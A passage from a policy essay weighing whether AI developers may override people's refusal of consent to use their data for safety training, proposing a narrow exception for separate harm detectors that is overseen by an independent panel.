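Opponents reply that almost any data could qualify as safety data. More medical text might prevent bad advice, more code might prevent security flaws, and more news might help a model resist false claims. Anthropic's exception for flagged chats is already worded this broadly. A company that wants data for a better product has an incentive to describe it as safety data, and the same model can serve both purposes.

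Opponents can also argue that consent matters most for this material. Someone who refuses to share a recipe loses little if a developer ignores her, while a victim of abuse loses control over her story a second time. NudeNet shows how researchers can end up passing around images of the people they meant to protect. The hash system avoids this because companies receive only codes, whereas a training set normally contains the text or image itself.

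The evidence for a broad exception is also weak. No published comparison has found that a model trained on text whose writers refused consent is safer than one trained on permitted text and good substitutes. A developer could test much of the claim without overriding anyone's refusal, by training one detector on messages from volunteers and another on invented messages, then comparing their mistakes. If the real messages made no difference, the developer would have no reason to seek an exception.

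A narrow exception to consent is easier to defend. It would let developers use the data only to train a separate detector for a named harm, one that never writes text for users, and only after tests had shown that substitute data did not work. The developer would remove identifying details, delete the originals after training and publish how much data it had used. Threats and scams could meet these conditions. Developers should still need the author's permission to use a victim's account, because the exception is meant to protect victims. General pretraining should not qualify, since nobody can confine what a chatbot learns to one purpose.

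The developer shouldn't decide alone whether a request meets the conditions. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection wants research ethics boards to look closely at where AI projects get their data, but most companies don't have to consult one. A regulator could use its legal authority to impose penalties, though a government could stretch "safety" to cover criticism of itself. An independent panel could include people who have experienced the harm in question, but its independence would depend partly on who funds it. The Star reports that even NCMEC receives money from Amazon, which holds a seat on its board. If the panel published its decisions and let the people affected appeal to a court, it would at least be harder for a company or a ministry to expand the exception unnoticed.
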